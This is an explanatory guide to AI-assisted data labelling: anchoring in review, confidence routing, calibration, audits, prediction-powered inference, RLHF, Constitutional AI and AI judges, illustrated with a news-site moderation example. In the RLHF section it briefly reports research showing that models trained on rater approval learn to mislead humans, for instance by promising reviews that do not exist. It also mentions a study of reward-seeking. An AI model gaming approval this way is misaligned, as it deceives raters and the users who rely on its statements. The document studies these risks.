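Teams often use reviewed labels to test the model that suggested them, which makes the test circular. Schroeder and colleagues calculated GPT-4's F1 score for each of 20 themes, first against labels from unaided annotators and then against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. The average rose from 0.47 to 0.79 for GPT-4, and from 0.44 to 0.79 for Llama. The largest rise for any theme was from 0.20 to 0.76, when GPT-4 identified talk of health education and support by community organisations. On "discussion of post-pandemic future", where GPT-4 already matched the unaided annotators well, its score stayed at 0.81.

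The model's answers did not change between the two tests. An invented example with 100 comments shows where the improvement comes from. People working alone call 20 comments abusive. Model A also flags 20, but only 10 are the same ones. Other people then review the comments while seeing A's answers. They accept 7 of its 10 mistaken flags and label 6 of the 10 abusive comments it missed as harmless. A rival, Model B, also flags 20 comments, but nobody sees its answers.

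| | Labels from people working alone | Labels from people who saw A's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comments labelled abusive | 20 | 21 |
| Flags by A that match the labels | 10 | 17 |
| F1 of model A | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Flags by B that match the labels | 14 | 11 |
| F1 of model B | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Each F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the number of comments flagged plus the number labelled abusive, so A's second score is 34 / 41 = 0.83. B loses four matches because reviewers dropped abusive comments that B had found, and gains one because B shares one of A's mistakes. The news site would release the worse filter because of its score on a human-reviewed test set.

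When people see a model's labels before judging them, their rate of agreement with the model partly reflects how persuasive its answers were. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts and corrected those they disagreed with. Their agreement with the model and with each other was between 70% and 80%. The researchers then tried having them label without seeing the model's answers, but returned to the first method for another 160 texts. Thomas and colleagues warn of a related problem they call circular validation, in which one AI system checks another's output and both share the same faults.

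### Keeping the human judgment independent

There are at least three remedies, and they take very different amounts of reviewers' time. Suppose that a person takes 30 seconds to judge a comment, that the model and the person disagree on 15% of the 10,000 comments, and that two models also disagree on 15%.

| Method | Human judgments | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| People review every label with the model's answer in view | 10,000 | 83 |
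| People judge first, then look again where the model differs | 11,500 | 96 |
| Two models label, and people see only the conflicts | 1,500 | 12.5 |
| People label a separate test set of 500 comments, three people to each, without AI | 1,500 extra | 12.5 extra |

If review saves no time, as Schroeder and colleagues found, having people judge each item before seeing the agent's label takes only slightly longer than ordinary review. There is little direct evidence for judging first, however. Gao and colleagues adopted it at Duolingo because of research on how suggestions shape judgment, including the Schroeder experiment, but they did not compare it with another method. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports that a number pulled people's estimates more when it was shown before the background information than when it was shown afterwards. That experiment wasn't about labelling, and its statistics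 are unreliable, since it reports an effect size of about 0.5 but its averages imply nearly 0.8.

People also move towards an AI's answer when they have already recorded their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI system's estimate and answered again. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, for example from 30% to about 40% after seeing 50%. They moved whether or not the AI's estimate was better than their own, and they seemed to move further under time pressure. The labelling software should therefore save the first and second answers separately, so the team can train on the revised labels and test on the originals.

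Showing people two conflicting answers takes much less work. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) used this method to extract doctors' names, addresses and consulting hours from French medical directories printed between 1887 and 1906. Two models from different companies read each page. The system accepted a field when the models agreed and sent it to a person when they didn't. A second pair of models and a second person did the same, and a final reviewer settled the differences between the two teams. On a test page with about 380 fields, the first two people corrected 18.4% and 26.3% of the fields, and the final reviewer corrected another 4.2%. The remaining error rate was 0.3% of words, measured against a transcription people made without AI. On a larger sample of 105 pages, the models agreed on more than 85% of 13,595 fields.

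Yi argues that showing two conflicting answers reduces anchoring because there is no single suggestion to accept, but did not compare this with showing one answer. The test covered one page, and one of the first two people also did the final review, so the checks were less independent than intended.

The method also depends on the two models making different mistakes. Yi's first two models had error rates of 8.7% and 4.4%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong at most 0.4% of the time (0.087 × 0.044). But models that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes, and *JABER* (2026) warns that a system which treats their agreement as independent evidence can confidently accept a wrong label. This risk is greater when labeling abusive comments than when reading old directories. Two models that misread an address will often misread it differently, and their disagreement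 reveals the error. But when the only possible labels are "abusive" and "harmless", two models that are wrong about the same comment always agree.

The evidence is strongest for a separate test set, because the Schroeder experiment measured the inflation it prevents. It also takes little labeling, because a few hundred labels can be reused for many comparisons. The training labels can still contain the model's errors, but the test set shows the team how much those errors hurt performance.

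Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Features*, measured this problem with the British car marketplace Autotrader. They built a collection of adverts in which labels link phrases such as "heated seats" to the manufacturer's list of features for that car. A small model trained only on labels from a larger one, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored an F1 of 68.4% on adverts that Gemini had labelled and 55.2% on adverts that people had labelled. The gap may overstate the problem, because the two tests used different adverts and about a third of the disagreements the researchers examined came from errors in the human labels.

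AI had some influence even on those human labels. The annotators started by correcting phrases that an earlier Gemini model had marked, then chose features from a list that a model had helped to rank. A team that wants a test set free of this influence has to give its annotators the raw comments.

### Labelling as part of ordinary work

The people best qualified to label data are often busy with other work. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb in which support staff, the "agents" in the title, label data while they help customers. For each customer message, an AI system finds relevant company documents and drafts two replies. The staff member marks which draft is better and by how much, notes whether they will use it and why, rates the documents, and adds any that the system missed.

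Before this, Airbnb collected labels from old logs as a separate task, mostly in spreadsheets, and each model update took three months. Once the labels came from live work and fed an automated training process, updates took weeks. In the trial, 40 support staff in the messaging service for US customers labelled more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 a day each.

Zhao and colleagues report that these staff stayed as productive as colleagues who didn't label. That is a little surprising, because each of the four steps took a median of one to two minutes, or roughly an hour a day for 11 cases. The trial was short, and the researchers warn that a longer one could cause fatigue.

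Reviewers checked the labels against what the staff had done. If someone rated a policy document irrelevant and then quoted the policy to the customer, the label failed. Compared with the old method, agreement rose from 0.436 to 0.923 for document relevance, from 0.635 to 0.832 for the preferred draft, and from 0.721 to 0.775 for the decision to use it. Agreement between labels and behaviour doesn't show that the behaviour was right.

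The models improved as well. Airbnb's original system returned 63.4% of the relevant documents in its top 75 results. Training on the old kind of labels raised this to 67.0%, and training on the new kind raised it to 70.8%. The test cases came from the new system, so the test may have favoured models trained on that system's labels.

Preferences were an incomplete guide, since people may like a fluent draft and still decide not to send it. When Airbnb trained on clear preferences alone, the helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the replies cited the right documents less often. When it kept only the examples in which staff had used the preferred reply, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but citations were better than at the starting point.

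The staff don't have to label everything immediately. In a comparison of about 2,000 cases, it made little difference whether they completed most steps during the conversation or afterwards. The exception was listing documents the AI had missed, where agreement was 76.5% for immediate labels and 63.9% for delayed ones. Listing missing documents also protects against anchoring, because people must think about what neither AI draft contains. If they only chose between the drafts, they might not notice an error that both share. Whenever a moderator restores a comment, the news site could collect a similar label by asking for the reason while the moderator still remembers it.

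### When a model checks the annotators

A model can also check labels made by people. Ventirozos and colleagues recruited more than 40 university students, most of whom were not car experts, to choose which feature each phrase in an advert referred to. Gemini then did the same task on 1,301 of their records. Its agreement with the students had a kappa of 0.682, compared with 0.641 between pairs of students, though only 108 tasks had answers from two students. The researchers therefore claim only that the model was as reliable as one more human annotator. The statistical tests used with AI judges address whether such a comparison justifies replacing people altogether.

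Next, Gemini redid all 5,440 records, and the researchers measured how well each of the 44 annotator identities agreed with it. Their preregistered rule flagged annotators only if they agreed poorly with both the model and other people. It flagged nobody, because too few students had done the same tasks. The researchers then removed two identities based only on their disagreement with the model. One was a pilot session with a kappa of 0.03 on 6 records, and the other was an annotator with a kappa of 0.23 on 24 records.

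These scores alone are weak grounds for removing anyone, particularly the score based on six records. But the researchers read all 30 affected records and found that both identities had misunderstood the task. One had linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel, for example. They replaced the 30 records with Gemini's answers. Agreement between people and the model then rose from 0.687 to 0.693, but the increase isn't evidence of better labels, since the researchers had removed annotators for disagreeing with the model.

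This kind of screening is reasonable when a person can look up the right answer. It is riskier when labeling abuse, because a reader from the group a slur targets may disagree with the model and most other annotators, and may be the person whose judgment the site most needs. On the news site, a low score should lead to a conversation with the annotator or a review of their labels, and a person should decide what happens next.

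### Annotators who quietly use AI

All of these checks assume that the human labels come from humans. Workers on online platforms can paste a question into a chatbot and submit its answer. Most of the evidence is about surveys and written answers, and the rates of chatbot use vary widely.

Prolific's *LLM use in research* puts language model use at about 30% on a complex task that made AI look attractive, and reports that simple measures cut it almost in half. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) studied 250 people who took a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. From records of typing, pasting and switching browser tabs, they estimated that under 10% of participants on Prolific used a language model, compared with more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had actually used one. They found no sign of AI use in a Prolific group they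 had asked not to use it, but use there was already so low that the request may have made little difference. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers.

Surveys completed entirely by AI agents seem to be much rarer. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a study by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Its lead author thinks most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts, because real chatbots did far better on the questions. Prolific funded the study and built the detector. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who had shown that chatbots could complete such surveys undetected, objected that outsiders can't verify the findings because the company hasn't shared the detector.

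Researchers who hire crowd workers often don't know how to respond when workers use AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI use. The most common clues were a typical AI style and suspiciously fast work, neither of which proves that a worker used AI. A little over half of the 44 had excluded the affected answers, while 13.6% had kept them without special treatment. Nine of the people who completed the survey said they had used generative AI for parts of it.

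Language model use is harder to detect in labels than in prose, because a label such as "harmless" has no writing style. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) instead measures what a worker's answers add to a model's. The team first labels the items with a common language model. Among items that the model labels identically, the team then checks whether two workers agree more often about the same item than about two different items.

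Suppose the model calls 100 comments harmless, and two careful annotators each find ten of them abusive, with eight in common. The annotators agree on 96 of the 100 comments. If the team compares one annotator's answer on one comment with the other's answer on a different comment, the answers match only about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The difference, 0.14, measures what both annotators noticed and the model did not. An annotator who copies the model calls all 100 comments harmless and agrees with a careful colleague 90% of the time in both comparisons, so the difference is zero.

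This is nearly the opposite of the screening in *Auto-Features*, where an annotator who copied a similar model would have looked excellent. A team that ranks its workers by agreement with a model may reward those who use the model to do their labeling.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on two sets of subjective labels, with simulated cheaters. It worked best against cheaters who copied a model or answered at random on some or all items. It could not reliably catch those who judged each item and then blended their judgment with the model's answer. The researchers expect that detecting them would require checking many answers against known correct ones.

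## Choosing which outputs people check

Reviewing every label may save no time, so a team has to leave most of the AI's labels unreviewed to save any. Suppose the news site now has 100,000 comments that readers have reported. The AI labels 30,000 of them abusive and 70,000 harmless, and 92% of its labels are right. Its 8,000 errors are 5,000 harmless comments that it called abusive (false positives) and 3,000 abusive comments that it called harmless (false negatives). Checking every comment at 30 seconds each would take 833 hours, but the site can pay for only about 170.

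### Least confident, most costly, or random

The site could use those hours to check the comments where the AI is least confident. A model can produce a confidence score with each label, and confidence routing sends the labels with low scores to people and accepts the rest. In this example, the least confident 20,000 comments contain 4,800 of the 8,000 errors. If reviewers fix 70% of those, perhaps missing the others because seeing the AI's label sways their judgment, they correct 3,360 labels and 4,640 errors remain. A random 20,000 comments would contain about 1,600 errors, and reviewers would fix about 1,120.

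Confidence scores don't measure how much harm an error would do. Suppose the AI has a 45% chance of mislabelling a borderline insult, and the mistake would do $1 of harm. The expected loss is 45 cents. If it has only a 5% chance of mislabelling a possible threat, but the mistake would do $200 of harm, the expected loss is $10. A team that wants to check the comments with the highest expected loss first should therefore rank them by the chance of an error multiplied by its harm.

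A random sample catches the fewest errors, but it lets reviewers estimate how many errors remain in the outputs nobody checked. Comments chosen for low confidence or high stakes don't allow this estimate because they aren't typical of the rest. In the example, 24% of the labels with the lowest confidence are wrong, three times the overall rate.

### When a comment is worth a person's time

A person should see an item when the expected loss from the AI's answer exceeds the cost of asking the person plus the expected loss from the person's answer:

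q × L > K + r × L

Here q is the chance that the AI's label is wrong, L is the harm a wrong label does, K is the cost of the person's time, and r is the chance that the label is still wrong after the person reviews it.

Suppose a wrong label costs the site $2, and checking a comment takes 30 seconds of a moderator's time, which costs 21 cents at $25 an hour. If reviewers fix 70% of errors and never change a correct label to a wrong one, r is 0.3 × q, and the rule becomes 0.7 × q × $2 > $0.21. The site should therefore send a person any comment with more than a 15% chance of a wrong label. Checking the 20,000 comments with the least confident labels costs about $4,200 and prevents $6,700 of harm. Checking the other 80,000 would cost $16,700 and prevent $4,500 of harm.

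The threshold can differ between labels. If missing an abusive comment costs $5, the threshold for comments the AI labeled harmless falls to 6%.

The engineer C. K. Chow published the basic form of this rule in 1970, for machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. The machine should reject a character, and leave it to someone else, when its best guess is too likely to be wrong. The acceptable chance of error depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. Chow's rule treats all rejections as equally bad and ignores whether the person who gets the item will do any better.

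Research on "learning to defer" addresses that gap by training a system on the expert's answers as well as the correct ones. Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of labelling a comment in a local dialect correctly, and a moderator who speaks the dialect has a 98% chance. Sending the comment to the moderator is worth 36 cents (0.18 × $2), more than the 21 cents it costs. If the AI is right about an ambiguous joke 55% of the time and the moderator 60%, sending the joke is worth only 10 cents, but routing by confidence alone would send it first.

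Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Reasoning Router*, trace learning to defer to papers from 2018 and 2020 and apply a related idea at the furniture retailer Wayfair. Their router estimates how likely a cheap model and a slower reasoning model each are to get an item right. It sends people the items that both models are predicted to get wrong. The performance of such a router is hard to guarantee because it depends on how accurate these predictions are.

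### Why the confidence score needs calibrating

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so 90% of the labels that a calibrated model scores at 0.90 are correct. The site's 15% threshold means "check everything below 0.85" only if the scores are calibrated. If the AI gives 0.95 to a group of comments that it labels correctly only 75% of the time, the site will leave them unchecked, although each check would be worth 35 cents.

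Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how closely confidence matches accuracy. It groups items by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) measured it on 15 labelling tasks. The paper compared 19 language models, which had to write their confidence as a number, with Jev, a commercial "decision model" that chooses from a fixed list of labels and gives a probability for each. Jev's median calibration error was 0.157, which was better than 16 of the language models. Three Claude models did better than Jev, at 0.066 to 0.075, so we can no longer assume that language models can't state their confidence reliably.

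To calibrate the scores, the team can have people label a few hundred random comments without seeing the AI's answers. If the AI was right on 75% of the comments it scored near 0.95, the team then treats a score of 0.95 as a 75% chance of being right. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend repeating this for every new labelling task.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful routing. An AI that gave all 100,000 comments a score of 0.92 would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its scores wouldn't help anyone choose which comments to check. Ibrahim and Zaki found a small open model that had a lower calibration error than Jev, but its scores were almost useless for ranking. A site that has decided to check exactly 20,000 comments needs only the ranking, but a site that weighs the chance of an error against a cost in dollars needs calibrated probabilities.

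### How routing has performed in recent tests

Ibrahim and Zaki predicted, before collecting their results, that on the median task Jev would be at least 85% accurate on items where its confidence was 0.9 or higher. It was 81.5% accurate on those items, which made up 38% of the total. Accuracy passed 85% on six of the 14 tasks that had such items. It was 97.5% on figurative language but 61.1% on predicting toxicity, the task closest to the news site's. On a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev gave 78% of the items a confidence of 0.9 or more, and only 38% of those labels were right. They had also expected calibration to be unusually poor on Indian English dialect, but Jev was better calibrated there than any other model they tested. A team therefore can't predict from one task how routing will work on the next.

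Low-confidence items can go to a stronger model before a person. When Jev passed every item with confidence below 0.8 to Gemini 3.8 Flash, median accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, and the cost was 56% of Gemini's.

Routing can work well when errors do have low confidence scores. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written peer reviews whose average confidence was 0.91 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong. With a threshold of 0.80, it classified 79% of reviews automatically, with 94.7% accuracy. Results were weaker for machine translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist texts. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) estimates that reviewing the riskiest 20% of passages would catch 40% of major errors, and reviewing 40% would catch 63%. A panel of language models, rather than people, decided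 which errors were major. The news site's example, where the least confident fifth holds 60% of the errors, is more favourable.

At Wayfair, the task was to decide whether a photograph could serve as a product's main image under 11 rules. The cheap model was right 68.0% of the time and the more expensive reasoning model 69.3%. A trained router that sent 21.7% of the images to people raised accuracy to 82.8%. A simpler router that used only the models' reported confidence reached 82.0% while sending 20.0% to people. Most of the improvement therefore came from involving people, and the trained router's main advantage was that it used the reasoning model less.

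Lyu and colleagues counted every reviewed image as correct. If reviewers had fixed only 70% of the errors in the images they received, total accuracy would have been about 79%. That figure may be more realistic, because the models failed together mostly on subjective rules, such as whether the product is the main focus of the picture, and people disagree about those too.

TikTok uses routing in production. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a model that estimates the probability that a video breaks a rule. The system accepts the model's label if the probability is very high or very low, and sends everything in between to a person. If that person disagrees with the model, a second person decides.

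This cut human labour by 27% for sexually suggestive videos, 52% for clickbait and 85% for misleading promotions. Chen and colleagues set the thresholds so that overall quality would be no worse than with human labels alone. That standard was easy to meet for sexually suggestive videos, because the human labels had an F1 score of only 0.73. TikTok uses the labels to train its filters and to estimate how common each problem is, but does not remove videos based on these labels alone.

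Huang, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, matched 2,000 payment records to merchants. They accepted a label only when two models from different companies gave the same answer after a confidence threshold had removed the weaker matches. This left 367 records for people to review.

The share of labels that a system accepts automatically reveals little about how accurate they are. The tests below accepted similar shares:

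| Task | Labels accepted without a person | Accuracy of those labels |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in peer support | 78% | 38% |
| Product photographs | 78% | 78% |
| AI-written peer reviews | 79% | 95% |
| Payment records | 82% | 97% |

### Errors made with high confidence

Even perfect reviewers would leave 3,200 errors in the news site's data, because those errors are among the 80,000 comments that the AI was confident about, which don't go to reviewers. The payment records had the same problem. Their accepted labels contained 51 errors, and 46 of those were records that both models wrongly labelled "no match". The review queue had only nine records on which both models were wrong. Huang, Pei and Wang point out that people who reviewed only the disagreements would miss those 46 errors.

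Stricter thresholds made this worse because the system treated a rejected match as evidence that no match existed. Using the strict threshold for "no match" labels as well as for matches added 40 wrong labels. The researchers also checked two more models' answers, and all four models were wrong on 24 of the 46 records.

Confident errors often have a systematic cause. If the site's guidelines never mention coded insults, the AI may confidently label all of them harmless. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 labelled documents, describes how automatic error detection misses such mistakes. Common tools look for labels to which a trained model assigns a low probability. But where the original labelling rules were vague, the same mistakes recurred throughout the data, and a model trained on the data learned them and gave the wrong labels high confidence. The auditors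 concluded that only human review could establish the error rate.

Training a classifier on an AI's labels can also make it more confident in its errors. In the TikTok hate-speech comparison described earlier, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* reports that classifiers trained on human labels had an average confidence of 0.63 to 0.70 on the comments they got wrong, while those trained on the full sets of machine labels averaged 0.69 to 0.80. The classifiers trained on machine labels had a confidence above 0.90 on 11% to 39% of their errors. A site that trains its filter on AI labels and then uses the filter's confidence to choose which comments people check may therefore catch fewer errors than it used to.

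### Auditing what the system accepted

A random audit finds out how many of these errors there are. The site draws 400 comments at random from the 80,000 it accepted and has people judge them, which takes a little over three hours. If 4% of the labels are wrong, the audit should find about 16 errors. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 400) ≈ 0.019

or about 2 percentage points. The site can therefore conclude that between about 1,600 and 4,800 errors remain in the accepted comments. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks. If the audit finds no errors at all, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 600 comments.

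If the auditors miss errors, the estimate will be too low. If they also overlook 30% of errors, they will find about 11 instead of 16, and the site will estimate its error rate at 2.8%. The site should give this small job to its most careful people and, as with a separate test set, hide the AI's labels from them. It should also sample each kind of label separately. Huang, Pei and Wang recommend auditing especially the "no match" labels, since 46 of the 695 accepted "no match" labels were wrong, compared with only 5 of the 938 accepted matches. A separate sample for each language is also worthwhile, since Chen and colleagues' system wrongly marked 13.2% of acceptable videos as violations in the language group where it did worst, compared with 8.6%.

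TikTok samples labels that were accepted automatically at the same rate as human labels. In the French directory project described earlier, Yi also had a person check a random selection of the labels on which the two models agreed, in case both models were making the same mistakes. These checks have to continue after launch because the comments and the AI can both change.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, combine routing and random audits in one procedure. The team first decides what share of the AI's errors may escape checking. People then check every item below a confidence threshold and a small random share of the items above it. The threshold drops a little when they find an error below it and rises much further when they find one above it, because each error found by a spot check represents many others. If people spot-check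 5% of the items above the threshold and 40% of errors may escape, for instance, each error they find there represents about 20 errors and raises the threshold by 11 units, while an error below the threshold lowers it by 0.4.

Over time, this brings the share of unchecked errors close to the target, even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. Poor scores only mean that people have to check more. The expected share differs from the target by at most

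(1/s + 1/g) / n

where s is the size of the threshold's unit, g is the spot-check rate and n is the number of errors the AI makes. With s = 0.01, g = 0.05 and the site's 8,000 errors, the difference is at most 1.5 percentage points. Meeting a 40% target by random checks alone would mean checking 60,000 comments, whereas routing the least confident 20,000 and spot-checking 5% of the rest takes about 24,000 checks.

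Gibbs and colleagues replayed the procedure on existing data with known correct labels, including news articles labelled by political leaning. The share of missed errors stayed near the target in most tests and slightly exceeded it in a few, including one with prompts written to defeat automated safety checks. In another test, a stronger model took the place of the human auditor. The guarantee weakens when the AI makes few errors, and it assumes that auditors are always right. On the news site, 40% of the AI's errors would go unchecked, but 58% would remain, because reviewers would also miss 1,440 of the errors they check.

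### Estimating a total from a few hundred checks

Sometimes the site needs an overall figure, such as the share of reported comments that are abusive. The AI's labels give 30%, but the true figure is 28%, because 5,000 of its 30,000 "abusive" labels are wrong and it missed 3,000 abusive comments. Labelling another million comments with the same AI would not remove this bias.

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, corrects the AI's total with a small random sample of human labels. *PERRY* (2025) gives the formula:

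estimate = average AI label on all items + average of (human label − AI label) on the sample

An abusive label counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0. The difference between the labels, the person's minus the AI's, is −1 for a false positive, +1 for a false negative and 0 when they agree. In a random sample of 500, the site would expect 25 false positives and 15 false negatives. The average difference is (15 − 25) / 500 = −0.02, so the estimate falls from 30% to 28%.

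| Estimate from 500 human labels | Calculation of the margin | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 / 500) | 3.9 points |
| Human labels and the AI's labels | 1.96 × √((0.08 − 0.02²) / 500) | 2.5 points |

The margin shrinks because the person and the AI agree on 92% of the comments, so the differences between their labels vary little. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) defines the effective sample size as the number of human labels that would give the same margin without the AI. Here it is about 1,270, so the AI's labels narrow the margin as much as about 770 more human labels would.

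The AI's labels can be badly biased without biasing the result. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently confirmed that the method's margins are valid, and found that treating predictions as real data gives valid margins only under unrealistic assumptions, for example that the model's predictions follow the true pattern exactly. Errors in the AI's labels do make the estimate less precise. If more than about 20% of the comments were mislabeled, the simple formula would give a wider margin than human labels alone.

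*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that avoids this by multiplying the AI's labels by a weight in both parts of the formula. A weight of 0 ignores the AI's labels, and a weight of 1 gives the simple formula. For the news site, the best weight is about 0.79, which reduces the margin from 2.5 to 2.3 points. The team can also gain precision by keeping the AI's probabilities, because keeping only the top label treats a comment scored at 0.55 like one scored at 0.99. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that keeping the probabilities can make a real difference.

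The team has to choose the items people check at random or correct for how it chose them. Suppose people check all 20,000 of the least confident comments and a random 400 of the other 80,000. Each of the 400 had a 1 in 200 chance of selection, so it counts 200 times, while each of the 20,000 counts once. Sixteen errors among the 400 then represent an estimated 3,200 among the 80,000. The same correction lets a team check some groups more heavily than others. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses a random batch of human labels to predict which demographic groups the AI represents worst, then collects more human labels from those groups.

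The usual margin of error is unreliable when there are few human labels. For this case, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* suggests the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. The stated margin will be too narrow if the site checks it after every 50 comments and stops as soon as it likes the answer. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid however often the team looks and whenever it stops. A team without such a method should fix the number of checks before it starts.

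## Scoring model outputs for training with AI judges and human raters

Scoring errors do more damage when the scores train the model that wrote the outputs, because they affect what it writes next. If the scoring has a consistent flaw, training produces more of whatever the flaw rewards. Wrong labels on old comments, by contrast, stay as they are, and an audit can estimate how many there are.

Suppose the news site wants a model that writes the notice a reader receives after the site removes a comment. No program can test whether a notice is clear and fair, but the model can write two notices for the same case, and a rater can say which is better.

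### From comparisons to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgments to train a model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. People judge a set of outputs, and the team trains a second model, the reward model, to imitate their judgments. The team then trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The team needs the reward model because this last step requires far more scores than people could supply.

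When the judgments are comparisons, the reward model usually gives each output one number and fits the numbers to the raters' choices:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the scores of the two outputs. If raters choose a notice that names the broken rule over a vague one 73% of the time, the reward model learns to score the specific notice about 1 point higher. If they choose it 88% of the time, the gap is about 2 points.

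The news site wants accurate notices, but it collects approval from raters who spend a few minutes on each case, and it trains the model on a reward model's prediction of that approval. Wen and colleagues treat these as three separate rewards because a model can improve on predicted approval without becoming more accurate. If raters like notices that promise a personal review, and never check whether the site offers one, the trained model will promise reviews whether or not the site offers them.

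### Who makes the comparisons

A team can have model outputs compared by people, by an AI that follows written principles, or by people who read an AI's criticism as they judge.

Early RLHF typically needed tens of thousands of human judgments. At two minutes each, 20,000 comparisons would take the news site's raters 667 hours. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) add in *Constitutional AI* that nobody can read so many judgments and work out what a model would learn from them collectively.

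"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes a method, developed at Anthropic, in which people write the principles and an AI applies them. The researchers wrote 16 short principles about avoiding harm. A model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticised and rewrote each answer several times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers. That model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model, again using a random principle, chose the less harmful one. The researchers fitted a single reward model to 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

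Crowd workers found the resulting model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback about harm. The test somewhat favoured the new method, because Anthropic had collected the older human feedback under instructions that probably rewarded evasive answers, and it now told the crowd workers to prefer answers that explained a refusal. With too much training, the model became overly harsh or added stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

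*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used human judges to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that critiques code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code so that the errors would be known, and described each bug as if they had found it in review. The contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered code without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers used these ratings for RLHF, training a reward model on them and then training CriticGPT against that model.

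Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors and more than 80% on code with inserted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely beat CriticGPT, but the reviewers in the study were the contractors OpenAI actually used.

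Contractors who edited a critique from CriticGPT covered serious problems more fully than contractors working alone, and reported fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT did. But their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They often deleted its points and less often added new ones, so their main contribution was removing false alarms.

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques did so in 6% of cases. The gap overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers notice problems, because the critic also chose which answers the first group reviewed. A persuasive but mistaken critique could also lower a rating.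 McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether better reviewing produces a better model, because running the whole training process twice would have been too expensive.

Laboratories rarely publish the mix of human and AI comparisons behind their current models. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that training relies heavily on automatic graders, especially for coding, where unit tests can score an answer without a rater. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues report that leading laboratories are still greatly expanding this kind of training. Preference judgments remain useful where no test exists, and Miranda and colleagues (2025) train a system to route each comparison to either a person or an AI.

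### When an AI judge may replace a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a way to test whether an AI judge can replace human raters by comparing it with individual members of a group. An agreement rate with people, such as 80%, isn't enough to settle this because people also disagree with each other. The test needs at least three people to judge the same random sample of about 50 to 100 items.

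Suppose three moderators and an AI judge compare the same 100 pairs of notices. To compare the AI with one moderator, Ana, the team counts how many of the other two moderators agree with Ana on each pair and how many agree with the AI. Whichever has more agreement gets a point, and both get a point if they tie. If they tie on 78 pairs, Ana does better on 12 and the AI does better on 10, Ana has 90 points and the AI has 88.

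Calderon and colleagues give the AI an allowance because it is cheaper. They use 0.2 when it would replace experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A t-test then checks whether the AI's share of points is reliably higher than a threshold, the person's share minus the allowance. Here the AI's share is 0.02 lower than the person's, with a standard error of about 0.047. It exceeds the threshold by 0.13, or 2.8 standard errors, with an allowance of 0.15, and by 0.08, or 1.7 standard errors, with an allowance of 0.1.

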